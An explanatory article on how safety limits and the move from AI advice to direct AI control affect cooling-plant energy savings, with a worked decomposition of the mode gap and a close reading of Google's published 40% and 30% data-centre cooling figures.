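# Measuring the performance cost of safety constraints when AI moves from advising to acting

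## How AI controllers advise, act and stay within limits

An AI controller for an industrial plant is software that reads the plant's sensors, predicts how the plant would run under different settings, and picks the settings with the best predicted result, such as the lowest energy use. The software can recommend settings for people to accept or reject, or it can send them straight to the equipment. Direct control often comes with tighter safety limits, which may reduce the software's benefit.

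Much of the public evidence concerns cooling. Google began using AI recommendations to cool its data centres in 2016 and later let the software control the cooling directly. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) explained that the company had deliberately limited the new system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in exchange for safety and reliability. They did not say how much smaller the savings were.

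### One decision in a cooling plant

Many large buildings get their cooling from a chiller plant. Chillers are refrigeration machines that make cold water, pumps move the water around the building, and cooling towers outside release the heat. Each machine has a simple controller that tries to hold a target value, called the setpoint. A chiller with a setpoint of 44°F runs as hard as it must to produce water at that temperature. In most plants, a fixed set of written rules, called the "sequence of operations", determines the setpoints and when machines turn on and off. An AI controller takes over most of these decisions and leaves the machines' own controllers in place.

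*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system in detail. DeepMind and Google built the system and tested it with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building.

Every five minutes the software took in 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It then generated up to 100,000 candidate actions. Each candidate was a full set of values for the plant, including chiller setpoints between 40 and 52°F, a pump flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute, and the number of cooling towers. For every candidate, ten neural networks trained on the plant's own data predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 monitored conditions would reach. The software discarded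 candidates predicted to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the ten networks disagreed. About one time in twenty it tried a promising but less certain candidate to gather data. The software sent the chosen values to the building management system, the plant's ordinary control computer, which ran its own safety checks and could change the action before passing it on.

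The gains came from trade-offs that written rules handle crudely. When cooling towers supply colder water to carry heat away from the chillers, the towers use more power and the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather and the building's load. In the cases Luo and colleagues examined, the written rules kept the water temperature setpoint constant. The AI varied it, setting it lower on average, and the plant as a whole used less power.

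### Shadow, advisory and autonomous mode

Everything up to the choice of setpoints can be identical in all three modes. What differs is what happens next.

In shadow mode, the software computes setpoints that nobody applies, while the plant keeps running under its rule-based controller. Engineers can check the software's forecasts against what the plant did, but they can only predict what the software's setpoints would have saved. That prediction can be poor even when the forecasts look good. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on data from the rule-based controller often made forecasts that didn't depend on the setpoints at all, because the controller had hardly ever varied them. These networks forecast well from the sensor readings alone but were little use for choosing between actions.

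In advisory mode, which engineers also call open-loop use, the AI controller sends setpoints to an operator, who decides whether to apply them. In autonomous mode, or closed-loop use, it sends them to the equipment without anyone approving each one, though people can still take over.

Direct control can run much faster than advice that people must review and carry out. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, too many for any control room to review carefully. Google's operators told the developers that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, which led to the idea of direct control. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, describes the same problem in power grids, where human approval cannot keep up with the software if a person must digest every output and act on it within a fifteen-minute cycle.

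Real systems mix the modes. Operators of GNOCIS, a 1990s system for tuning power-station boilers, could apply its recommendations by hand or switch it to apply them automatically, and could also exclude individual parameters from the optimisation (Menzies, Sorge and Stallings, 1996, *GNOCIS a Tool for Continuous Combustion Optimization of Utility Boilers*). A boiler could therefore run in "closed loop" while people still controlled some of its settings. The cooling system of Luo and colleagues also mixed modes, because a hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run.

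Whether an AI controller is advising or acting depends on whether someone approves each action, not on what its outputs are called. Luo and colleagues call their system's outputs "recommendations", as does *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) in its summary of the work, but the system ran in autonomous mode. Once an operator flipped a switch, the plant accepted the outputs until a person or an automatic check turned the AI off.

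Most data centre operators are still wary of letting AI control equipment. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), from a data centre standards and research body, found that 31% of respondents would let AI set parameters such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, while 71% would let it analyse sensor data and sort alarms. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, recommends that language models only advise on heating and cooling, with conventional controllers making the decisions. Smolaks (2025), an Uptime analyst, wrote in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* that advice can build operators' confidence but cannot deliver the efficiency gains of full automation. That is plausible, because a person can act on only a few recommendations,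 but Smolaks offered no measurements and did not address how tighter limits might affect the gains from automation.

### The kinds of safety limit

The simplest limits are bounds on actions, such as the 40 to 52°F range for a chiller setpoint. Others restrict how quickly equipment settings may change. In the system of Luo and colleagues, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues capped the change in fan speeds and valve positions from one step to the next because large jumps may wear out the hardware. Luo and colleagues had 59 such bounds. Software can guarantee that it respects them because they apply to its own output.

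Bounds on predicted conditions are harder to enforce. For example, a rule may require the supply water to stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. The software can only predict that temperature, not set it directly, so the limit is only as reliable as the prediction. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for electricity grids, where restricting the actions is straightforward and keeping the resulting voltages and flows safe is the main difficulty. It also separates hard limits, which the system must never break, from soft ones, and limits that apply at every instant from limits on a total or average over time. Luo and colleagues treated their action bounds as hard and tolerated small breaches of the 24 condition bounds.

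The kind of bound engineers choose can matter a good deal. At one point a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water at 43°F. Because the limit applied to the supply water, the AI could raise the setpoint to 47°F and stay within it. If the engineers had instead capped the setpoint at 45°F, the plant would have kept making water colder than needed.

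Another kind of limit rejects uncertain actions. Luo and colleagues built this into the condition bounds. For each candidate, they added the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions (a measure of how much the predictions differ) to their average, and required the sum to stay within the limit. Suppose the limit is 45°F and two candidates both have an average prediction of 44.5°F. If the first has a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the sum is 44.8°F and the candidate passes. If the second has a standard deviation of 0.8°F, the sum is 45.3°F and the candidate fails, even though it might have been safe. Google's data centre system also eliminated low-confidence actions.

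The remaining protections sit outside the AI's own calculation:

- **A second check.** The local control system tests each incoming action against its own list of limits. At Google this came on top of a check against the operators' list before the action left the cloud.
- **Fallback to fixed rules.** In the system of Luo and colleagues, control went back to the sequence of operations if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if the limits left it with no permitted action at all.
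- **Human override.** Operators can switch the AI off at any time. In the same system, Trane then had to flip the switch by hand before the AI could resume.

Human override depends on the skill of the operators who would use it. Zhang and colleagues warn that operators lose their takeover skills during long, uneventful periods of autonomous operation, and that the AI's own metrics don't show this loss. They propose regular drills in which staff run the system without the AI.

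All of these limits can reduce performance, but in different ways. Bounds remove options. In the cooling system of Luo and colleagues, the action bounds cut a coarse search from about 10 million combinations to about 100,000. That count is a poor measure of lost performance, because most of the discarded combinations may have been useless. Performance suffers only if the best combination was among them. Fallback reduces the time the AI has to make savings, since it makes none while the fixed rules are running. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), on AI supervision of chemical processes, argues that control should pass to fixed safe logic or to an operator when measurements drift away from predictions. It also calls for a gate that blocks the AI from intervening when the process would stay within bounds anyway, and it acknowledges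 that more restraint reduces the share of time under autonomous control.

### Why limits tighten when approval ends

An operator who approves each recommendation also acts as an unusually flexible safety limit. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a constraint, but had great difficulty listing every constraint beforehand, let alone in mathematical form, because they had never had to. In advisory mode, much of this knowledge can stay in people's heads, since an operator who knows that a certain pump is unreliable can reject any recommendation that relies on it. Once the AI acts without approval, somebody has to write that knowledge down as limits, and engineers who are not sure they have captured it all will naturally leave a wide margin.

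Autonomous control also leaves less time to catch a mistake, because a bad action takes effect at once and may repeat every five minutes, while a bad recommendation does nothing until someone acts on it. Optimisers tend to end up at the limits of their allowed range, where operation is often cheapest, so a carelessly set limit is a hazard.

*AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024), from the vendor Phaidra, is an invented operator's diary, so it is evidence of the company's intended practice, not of results. In the diary, autonomous control starts with setpoint limits well inside what the customer's contract allows, and the engineers loosen them after some months of stable running. Lazic and colleagues took their safe ranges from historical data, and suggested starting cautiously and widening the range step by step where no such data exist. A range based on historical data is sensible,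 but it excludes untried settings that may offer some of the savings.

Some of the tightening is unintentional. Several times, Luo and colleagues found that the AI's limits ruled out actions it would otherwise have taken, even though the old rule-based controller it was meant to outperform had taken them. They and Trane then relaxed the limits.

### Baselines and savings

A saving is relative to a baseline, the energy the plant would have used without the AI. If a plant would have used 10,000 kilowatt-hours in a day under its fixed rules but used 9,000 with the AI, it saved 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or 10% of the baseline.

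Nobody can observe the 10,000, because the plant ran only one way that day. The previous day isn't a reliable comparison, since it may have been hotter or the building emptier. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by alternating daily between the AI and the rules, dropping the first two hours after each switch, and comparing only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. They found savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites.

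The measured saving also depends on how well the baseline was tuned. The engineers had tuned the fixed rules before those trials, and Luo and colleagues pointed out that the AI would probably have shown a larger saving against an average plant. In the example above, if the untuned rules would have used 10,500 kilowatt-hours, the same 9,000 would count as a saving of 14%, with no improvement in the AI or reduction in the electricity bill. So if a plant compares its advisory AI with how it ran last year, and its autonomous AI with newly tuned rules, it will see a drop in savings that is unrelated to safety limits.

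Suppose a plant's operators have followed an AI's advice for a summer, with a measured saving of 10%. The owners now want to let the AI control the plant directly, and have asked the manager to forecast the saving. Acting on every cycle, including at night and at weekends, should increase it, but working within narrower limits and spending some hours in fallback may reduce it. The operators also rejected some of the AI's advice over the summer, which may have lost the plant savings or prevented mistakes. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published results are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another facility can achieve, so the manager has to use the plant's own records, and perhaps a trial, to work out whether 10% is too high a forecast or too low.

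## Defining the gap and the part of it caused by safety limits

Before forecasting anything, the manager has to find out what the 10% measures. An advisory trial can produce three savings figures, and any of them could pass for the benefit of the AI:

- The predicted benefit is the saving that the AI's model forecasts if people carry out all of its advice.
- The benefit when followed is the saving that engineers measure in the hours when operators do carry it out.
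- The benefit over all operating time is the saving for the whole period, including the hours when operators rejected the advice or had no time for it.

An invented example shows how much these savings figures can differ. Under its fixed rules, a plant would use 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a month. The model predicts that it would use 700 MWh if operators took all the advice, a saving of 30%. The operators take the advice only during hours that account for 800 MWh of the baseline, and in those hours the plant uses 600 MWh, a saving of 25%. For the rest of the month it runs on its fixed rules and uses the full 200 MWh, so the month's total is 800 MWh, a saving of 20%.

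Only the 20% can be compared with a figure for autonomous mode, and that figure must also include the hours when the AI was off. The 25% excludes the hours when the advice did not help, and operators may have followed the advice mainly when it was easy to follow.

The 30% is the least reliable of the three. An optimiser picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use, so it is more likely to pick actions whose energy use the model underestimates. The forecast for the chosen action therefore tends to be too optimistic, even if the model's errors cancel out across all actions. This is called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives a short proof for a simple case, in which a rule picks whichever decision would have performed best on past data. On average, that decision's performance on the past data is at least as good as its true performance,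 and typically better.

The error can be large. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a refugee-placement scheme in which no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method of evaluating placements, with a predictive model, still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 relevant papers they found in *Management Science*, 53 used this method, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy.

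Measured savings from energy programmes also fall short of forecasts. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) compared engineering projections with utility records for more than 9,800 homes in an Illinois programme that pays for insulation, new furnaces and similar work. The average home achieved about 51% of the projected saving. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), notes that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of predictions with the energy a data centre later saves.

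Predictions also depend heavily on which actions the researchers count as acceptable. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, used a model and a year of cooling records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to estimate how much energy small changes in coolant temperature and flow would have saved. They estimated 82.1 MWh, but only 13.4 MWh after applying stricter checks. Nobody made the changes, so both figures are predictions.

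### Four ways to run the same plant

Moving from advisory to autonomous mode usually changes both who carries out the actions and how tight the limits are. To separate their effects, the manager needs results for four cases, all of which are available for the constructed plant. Each figure is for a whole month, and the top left cell is the 800 MWh from above.

| | Wide limits | Narrow limits | Constraint cost |
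|---|---|---|---|
| People carry out the advice | 800 MWh (20% saved) | 850 MWh (15% saved) | 5 points |
| The AI acts directly | 740 MWh (26% saved) | 820 MWh (18% saved) | 8 points |
| Execution effect | +6 points | +3 points | |

Let S be the saving as a percentage of the baseline. Let P and A stand for people and the AI, and W and N for wide and narrow limits, so that S(P,W) is the saving when people act within wide limits. The differences of interest are:

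- Mode gap: G = S(P,W) − S(A,N)
- Constraint cost for the AI: C(A) = S(A,W) − S(A,N)
- Execution effect within wide limits: X(W) = S(A,W) − S(P,W)

Subtracting the execution effect from the constraint cost cancels S(A,W) and leaves the mode gap, so G = C(A) − X(W).

In the constructed plant, the mode gap is 20 − 18 = 2 percentage points. The tighter limits reduce the AI's performance by 26 − 18 = 8 points, or 80 MWh a month, but the AI gains 26 − 20 = 6 points by carrying out its own advice more fully than people do. A manager who saw only the 20 and 18 might therefore conclude that the limits have almost no effect.

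The same subtraction works if the manager first tightens the limits while people are still in charge and then hands control to the AI. The constraint cost is then C(P) = S(P,W) − S(P,N) = 5 points, the execution effect is X(N) = S(A,N) − S(P,N) = 3 points, and the mode gap is again 5 − 3 = 2 points.

Both splits are valid. The limits reduce performance by 3 points more for the AI than for people, presumably because the operators made less use of the extra room. That 3-point interaction comes from the limits and the change of control jointly, and the order of subtraction determines which of them it is counted under. Averaging the two orders gives 6.5 points for the limits and 4.5 for the change of control, but no decision at the plant depends on the average. The relevant figure for the limits is 8 points if the owners have settled on autonomous mode and are deciding whether to loosen its limits,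 and 5 if an insurer wants to impose the narrow limits while people still approve each action.

Christensen and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining the missing savings in Illinois. They estimated that errors in the engineering models could explain up to 41% of the shortfall, poor workmanship up to 43%, and households using more energy once it became cheaper up to 6%. Each estimate is an upper bound because the causes can interact, although the researchers found that these interactions were small. Interactions may not be small in a plant, and in the constructed plant the interaction is larger than the mode gap.

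How to count savings lost during fallback depends on what caused it. If conflicting limits left the AI with no permitted action, as sometimes happened to Luo and colleagues, the lost savings are part of the constraint cost, because different limits would have prevented the loss. Savings lost because of a broken network connection are part of the execution effect.

### Why a perfect optimiser gains nothing from fewer options

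Suppose the wide limits permit every action that the narrow limits permit, and some others. A perfect optimiser predicts exactly how much energy each permitted action would use, and picks the one that uses least. Its choice within the narrow limits is also available within the wide ones, so it never uses more energy within the wide limits than within the narrow ones. Its constraint cost is therefore never below zero.

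The cost is zero when the best action lies within the narrow limits. The argument applies to both single actions and month-long plans, because any plan that obeys the narrow limits also obeys the wide ones.

These assumptions may not hold in a real plant. The new limits may permit actions that the old ones forbade. For example, an engineer who replaces a cap on a setpoint with a cap on a predicted temperature may forbid some actions and permit others for the first time. The optimiser may also be minimising something other than the monthly bill. An optimiser that looks only 15 minutes ahead, like that of Luo and colleagues, may pick an action that increases the chillers' load later in the day, so a limit that blocks the action could reduce the month's total. The most important assumption is that the optimiser has the true energy use of every action, which no real controller has.

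### How tighter limits can improve results

Bastani and colleagues give a simple example with one setting, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line from zero to a peak, then falls in a straight line back to zero at a setting of 1. If the peak has a height of 10 and is at a setting of 0.99, a straight line through the origin, fitted to data spread evenly over the whole range, has a slope of 9.95. It fits well, with a typical error of about 0.6, because it is far off only in the last hundredth of the range.

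An optimiser using this line would choose a setting of 1, where the line is highest. The predicted benefit there is 9.95, but the real benefit is zero. If an engineer had capped the setting at 0.99, the optimiser would have chosen 0.99 and obtained the full benefit of 10. Even a crude cap at 0.5 would have yielded about 5. Both caps have a negative constraint cost, meaning the controller does better with fewer options.

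Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, since a benefit seldom collapses after such a tiny change. They argue that the underlying problem gets worse in realistic cases, because a model with many inputs has many more combinations of inputs where data are sparse and errors are large. Optimisers tend to choose those combinations when the errors make them look better than they are. Limits based on a plant's historical range, and limits that reject uncertain actions, rule out many of these combinations, so I expect them to improve performance more often than other limits do.

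Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, provide a less artificial case, although they don't present it as one about safety limits. They trained a controller in a simulator calibrated to a real office building in California and tested it on a mild summer day. The building's rule-based schedule cost $41.27 a day, and the trained controller cost $37.18. Holding both of the controller's settings at their lowest permitted values all day cost $35.51 and would have left nobody in the building uncomfortable. The controller was allowed to do this but didn't, mainly because its training began with records from the old schedule, which ran the heating water far too hot. When Li and Zhang trained it without those records, the cost fell to $35.57.

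Holding the settings at their minimum is the narrowest possible limit because it permits only one action. That limit has a constraint cost of −$1.67 a day, or about −4 points of the schedule's cost, relative to the first trained controller, and nearly zero relative to the retrained one. On a cold day, when the building needs its boiler, the same limit could leave people too cold. A constraint cost therefore applies to a particular controller in particular conditions, and a limit that helps a poor model may hurt once the model improves.

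Limits can also help a controller while it learns. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trained simulated robot cars with a safety filter, which is software that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In one task, a car had to drive fast around a circle without hitting the walls. A car with a filter that looked ahead to check that it could still stop safely learned faster and ended with a higher score than a car with no filter. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning by preventing unproductive attempts that would have ended in the wall.

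A constraint cost can be negative only up to a limit. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), on choosing between plans for organisations, shows that a chosen plan falls short of the best available one by at most 2ε + δ. Here ε is the model's largest error for any permitted plan, and δ is the gap between the chosen plan's predicted value and the highest predicted value. The error counts twice because the model may overestimate the chosen plan's value by ε and underestimate the best plan's value by ε.

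The bound also applies to safety limits. The best action within the wide limits is at least as good as any within the narrow ones, so tightening the limits can't improve the result by more than 2ε + δ. If a model's predicted savings are never wrong by more than 1.5 points (ε) and its search comes within 0.5 points of the best prediction (δ), the constraint cost can't be lower than −3.5 points.

Knowing ε is difficult because it has to cover actions that nobody has tried, and a low average error on past data is weak evidence of the error on those actions. In the constructed plant, the model predicted a saving of 30% and the AI achieved 26% within the same wide limits, so ε is at least 4 points. The bound is then no tighter than −8 points, which is too loose to be much use.

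### Choosing the wide limits

Measuring the cost of safety limits against a controller with no limits does not give a useful figure. With no limits, a cooling plant would save the most energy, 100%, by switching everything off. The narrow limits in the constructed plant would then have a constraint cost of 82 points.

A case described as "unconstrained" usually still has some limits. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) simulated Frontier's cooling with and without limits on how fast equipment settings could change. They predicted a saving of 30.1% in the "unconstrained" case and 27.8% with the limits, a difference of 2.3 points. Both cases had to keep the water returning from the computer below the equipment's maximum temperature, so the difference doesn't include any saving lost to the temperature limit.

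Jadhav and Liu also express the result as a "recovery ratio", the share of the wider saving that remains under the limits. The ratio is 92% (27.8 ÷ 30.1) in their results and 69% (18 ÷ 26) in the constructed plant. It is useful for comparing plants of different sizes, but it depends on the choice of the wider case, which may be arbitrary.

The deployer can't remove some limits because they come from physics or from other equipment, such as a building management system with its own safety checks. When Li and Zhang lowered the minimum water temperature in their simulated building by 10°C, the daily cost fell by only three cents, because nearly all of the cost came from fans and pumps that couldn't be turned off. When they lowered the minimum by another 10°C, the simulator sometimes rejected the setting because it would have made the heating water colder than the outside air.

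Whether a safety measure reduces performance at all can depend on the choice of reference. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect safety filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, loses no performance in the long run compared with the best policy that is always safe. Any loss against this reference must therefore come from a filter that blocks too much or from incomplete training. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, and it doesn't show that a filtered system would perform as well as a policy that takes risks. The alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one, also depends on the choice of reference.

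For most plants, the best choice of wide limits is the set that operators worked within during the advisory trial, written out in full, because people have run the plant that way and measured the result. The list should include the rules that operators apply from memory, such as going easy on an unreliable pump. Otherwise the wide limits will permit actions that no operator would have taken, and the constraint cost will include the performance lost by ruling those actions out.

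### When the AI can't safely run within wide limits

Researchers often should not run the case in which the AI acts within wide limits, because the narrow limits exist to prevent it. Su and colleagues found that researchers have tested safe reinforcement learning on real equipment mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, and that work on power grids relies mostly on simulation.

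The other three cases may still be safe to run, and they are enough for one complete split of the mode gap. If people work within the narrow limits for a while, the manager learns that the limits reduce the saving by 5 points when people are in control, and that handing control to the AI then adds 3 points. The manager still doesn't know how much the limits reduce the AI's saving. Assuming the same 5-point reduction gives an estimated saving of 18 + 5 = 23% for the AI within wide limits, but the true figure in the constructed plant is 26%.

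Using the model's prediction for the missing case causes the opposite error. It gives a constraint cost of 30 − 18 = 12 points instead of 8, because it compares a forecast with a measurement and includes the forecast's 4-point overestimate in the result. Estimating the untested case properly requires a simulator or a model that engineers have checked against the plant.

The manager could also widen the limits part of the way, as far as the safety engineers accept. If the AI used 790 MWh within these intermediate limits, it would save 21%, and moving from there to the narrow limits would reduce the saving by 3 points. The manager should report those 3 points as the measured loss from that smaller step, and either leave the loss from the full move from wide to narrow limits blank or give it as an estimate.

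### Counting the harm avoided

The performance lost to safety limits should be weighed against the harm those limits prevent. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers trained for a simulated group of eight houses in Morocco. One saved 27.6% of the energy that a rule-based controller used, and the other saved 2.4%. But with the controller that saved more, at least one house was outside the comfort range of 20 to 26°C for 37.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the other. The discomfort was worst in a crowded house that warmed up faster than the controller allowed for.

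Safety constraints don't explain the 25-point difference in savings, because both controllers worked within the same limits on their settings and differed in their learning algorithms. The difference does show that energy savings can mislead when reported without a measure of harm. A reader who saw only the savings would think the second controller had failed, although it cut violations by two-thirds compared with the old rules.

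When the harm can be priced, the cost of the limits and the harm they prevent can be compared in dollars. Suppose electricity costs the example plant $100 per MWh, so the narrow limits cost $8,000 a month. Suppose also that the limits make a cooling failure less likely, and that a failure would cost $2 million. The limits pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of a failure by more than 0.4 percentage points a month.

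The energy in that sum is fairly easy to measure, but the risk is not. A 0.4% chance of failure a month means about one failure every 21 years, so a summer-long trial would probably have none under either set of limits. The engineers would have to judge the risk from smaller, more frequent events, for example by recording how often and for how long the supply water went above its limit.

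## Reading Google's 40 and 30 percent cooling savings

A manager who can't run all four cases might look to Google, which has published savings for both modes. It reported a 40% saving in cooling energy in 2016, when its AI gave recommendations, and a saving of about 30% in 2018, when the AI controlled the cooling directly within tighter limits. The two results come from different sites, periods and baselines, so the tighter limits could have reduced the saving by much more or much less than the 10-percentage-point difference between them.

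### The 2016 test

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a test at one working data centre. Evans and Gao trained neural networks on the site's sensor records to predict its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the software could avoid actions that would break operating limits.

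The published evidence is a chart of one "typical" day of testing. PUE fell sharply when Google turned the AI on and jumped back up when Google turned it off. This is good evidence that the AI had an effect, because the equipment and the season were the same throughout. It is weaker evidence of how much the AI would save in a year, and Evans and Gao did not say how many days they tested. They also described the saving both as "up to 40 percent", which implies a best case, and as a reduction that the system could "consistently achieve", which implies a normal result.

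The 40% saving applies only to cooling. Evans and Gao equated it with a 15% reduction in overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, that reduction would lower the PUE to 1.17. Data Centre Magazine (2026) instead reported a 15% improvement in PUE itself, which would take the same site to 1.02, with almost no overhead left. It also credited the 40% saving to Google's whole global fleet, not to a test site.

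The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey estimated in the news article *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) that cooling accounts for about 10% of a data centre's energy use. At that share, a 40% cooling saving would reduce the site's total energy use by about 4%, and a 30% saving would reduce it by about 3%.

### Whether people were carrying out the advice

The 2016 result counts as advisory only if people were applying the settings, and some of the evidence suggests they weren't. The chart labels the hours with the AI on "ML Control", although Evans and Gao called the outputs "recommendations" in their text. In Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that the system "controls about 120 variables", including fans and windows. TWIML AI's *Google Uses Machine Learning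 to Cut Datacenter Power Usage* also took the AI to be controlling the plant, but noted that Google's post did not describe the control system.

Jim Gao, who worked on the project, gave a clearer account in a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. He said the pilot was not autonomous, and experts like him reviewed the recommendations and entered them by hand. Gao was speaking eight years later, as head of a company that sells autonomous control, but Gamble and Gao also wrote in 2018 that operators vetted and implemented the original system's actions. The test was therefore most likely advisory, and Hassabis was probably using "controls" loosely.

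The 40% figure came from an unusual kind of advisory use. Gao recalled sitting with the plant's operators in an Iowa data centre and trying recommendations that they all thought were wrong. The acceptance rate must have been far higher than in normal operation, where operators grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for new instructions. So the 40% is best read as the saving when people follow the advice. The saving over all operating time was probably lower. That is the figure to compare with autonomous mode, but Google does not appear to have published it.

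Gao also said that the pilot stayed within the limits operators and engineers already had in place, including those on temperatures, minimum pump speeds and how quickly chillers could turn on and off. These are the wide limits in the comparison.

### Direct control in 2018

Gamble and Gao reported that savings at several data centres averaged around 30% under direct control. They measured performance in kilowatts per ton (kW/ton), the power a cooling plant draws for each ton of cooling it delivers. A ton is a rate of heat removal, equal to about 3.5 kilowatts. They had deliberately narrowed the system's operating range, which reduced the savings, but planned to widen it later to save more.

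| | 2016 result | 2018 result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | 40%, also worded "up to 40 percent" | About 30% on average |
| Sites | One (Gao later recalled "a couple") | Several |
| Period | A typical test day; total length not given | Trailing twelve months, about nine months after launch |
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | kW per ton of cooling |
| Baseline | Apparently the same site with the AI off | Historical performance before AI control |
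| Mode | Advisory | Autonomous |
| Limits | Those the operators already used | A deliberately narrower range |

### The rise from 12% to 30%

Gamble and Gao reported that the cooling savings rose from 12% at the launch of autonomous control to around 30% over nine months. They attributed the rise to more data. Their chart covers September 2017 to July 2018 and plots the "trailing twelve-month AI performance" alongside the number of training examples, which grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million.

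A trailing twelve-month figure is normally an average over the latest twelve months. If Google calculated its figures this way, the launch figure covered a year in which the AI had hardly controlled anything, and the figure nine months later still included three months from before the launch.

An average like this can rise steadily and look like learning even if the AI never improves. Suppose the saving was 12% in every month before the launch, jumped to 36% on the first day of direct control, and stayed there. After one month the average would be (11 × 12 + 36) ÷ 12 = 14%. It would then rise by two percentage points a month, reaching (3 × 12 + 9 × 36) ÷ 12 = 30% after nine months.

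In that case, something other than direct control must have produced the 12% saving before the launch. The recommendation system is a plausible source. If so, advice saved about 12% over a normal year at these sites, and direct control saved about 36% despite its tighter limits. This is speculative, but it fits the published numbers, even though the 40% and 30% figures seem to show that advice saved more.

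Gamble and Gao may instead have averaged only the months since the launch, which would fit their description of the 12% as the AI's initial performance. In that case, the AI must have improved a great deal, or conditions must have become much more favourable. If the average rose steadily, from 28% after eight months to 30% after nine, the saving in the ninth month alone would have to be 9 × 30 − 8 × 28 = 46%. Under either method, the AI was probably saving more than the published average of 30% by the summer of 2018.

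More data is a reasonable explanation for a real improvement. An AI in direct control varies the settings more than fixed rules do, so it produces more useful records to learn from. But the chart is weak evidence that more data increased the savings. The number of examples grew in a nearly straight line, so anything else that changed steadily over those months would match the savings just as well. Google could have tested the explanation by running the September model again for a few days in July.

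How much the season matters depends on how Google calculated the average. A twelve-month average covers every season, so seasonal effects largely cancel out. An average that began in September would have included a whole winter before it reached the next summer. Cooling takes less energy in cold weather under almost any rules, so comparing a winter-heavy average with a full-year baseline would credit the AI with some savings that came from the weather. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data centre operator, said that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water, so some of the winter saving may have been the AI's own work. Gamble and Gao did not describe any adjustment for weather.

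Google may also have loosened the limits during the nine months. Gamble and Gao used the future tense when they wrote about expanding them, which suggests that most of the loosening was still to come, but they did not say that the limits had stayed fixed. If engineers did relax some of them, part of the rise was performance previously lost to the limits. The mix of sites may have changed too, since Gao said in Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* that the system was live in multiple data centres and that Google planned to add more.

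### What the figures would imply if they were comparable

If the same plant used 100 units of cooling energy without AI, it would use 60 with the 2016 advisory saving and 70 with the 2018 autonomous saving. Autonomous mode would achieve three quarters of the advisory saving (30 ÷ 40) and use 16.7% more energy than advisory mode (70 ÷ 60). With the launch figure of 12%, autonomous mode would use 88 units, which is 46.7% more than advisory mode, and achieve 30% of the advisory saving.

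The manager whose operators saved 10% by following advice might therefore forecast savings of 7.5% for autonomous mode, with only 3% at first. Some press coverage made this reasoning seem natural. SiliconANGLE (2018) noted that the 30% was less than the earlier maximum of 40%, then gave Google's explanation that it had deliberately constrained the software. Trellis made a different mistake by attributing the 30% to the AI's recommendations, as if Google had handed over control only afterwards.

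### Why the 10 points are not a constraint cost

Even if the sites, periods and baselines had matched, the 10-point difference would be a mode gap, which is the constraint cost minus the execution effect, as the previous section showed. Google published one figure for people acting within wide limits and another for the AI acting within narrow ones, but none for people within narrow limits or the AI within wide ones. The constraint cost would be 15 points if acting every five minutes, without waiting for someone to read an email, added 5 points to the savings, and 10 points if it added nothing.

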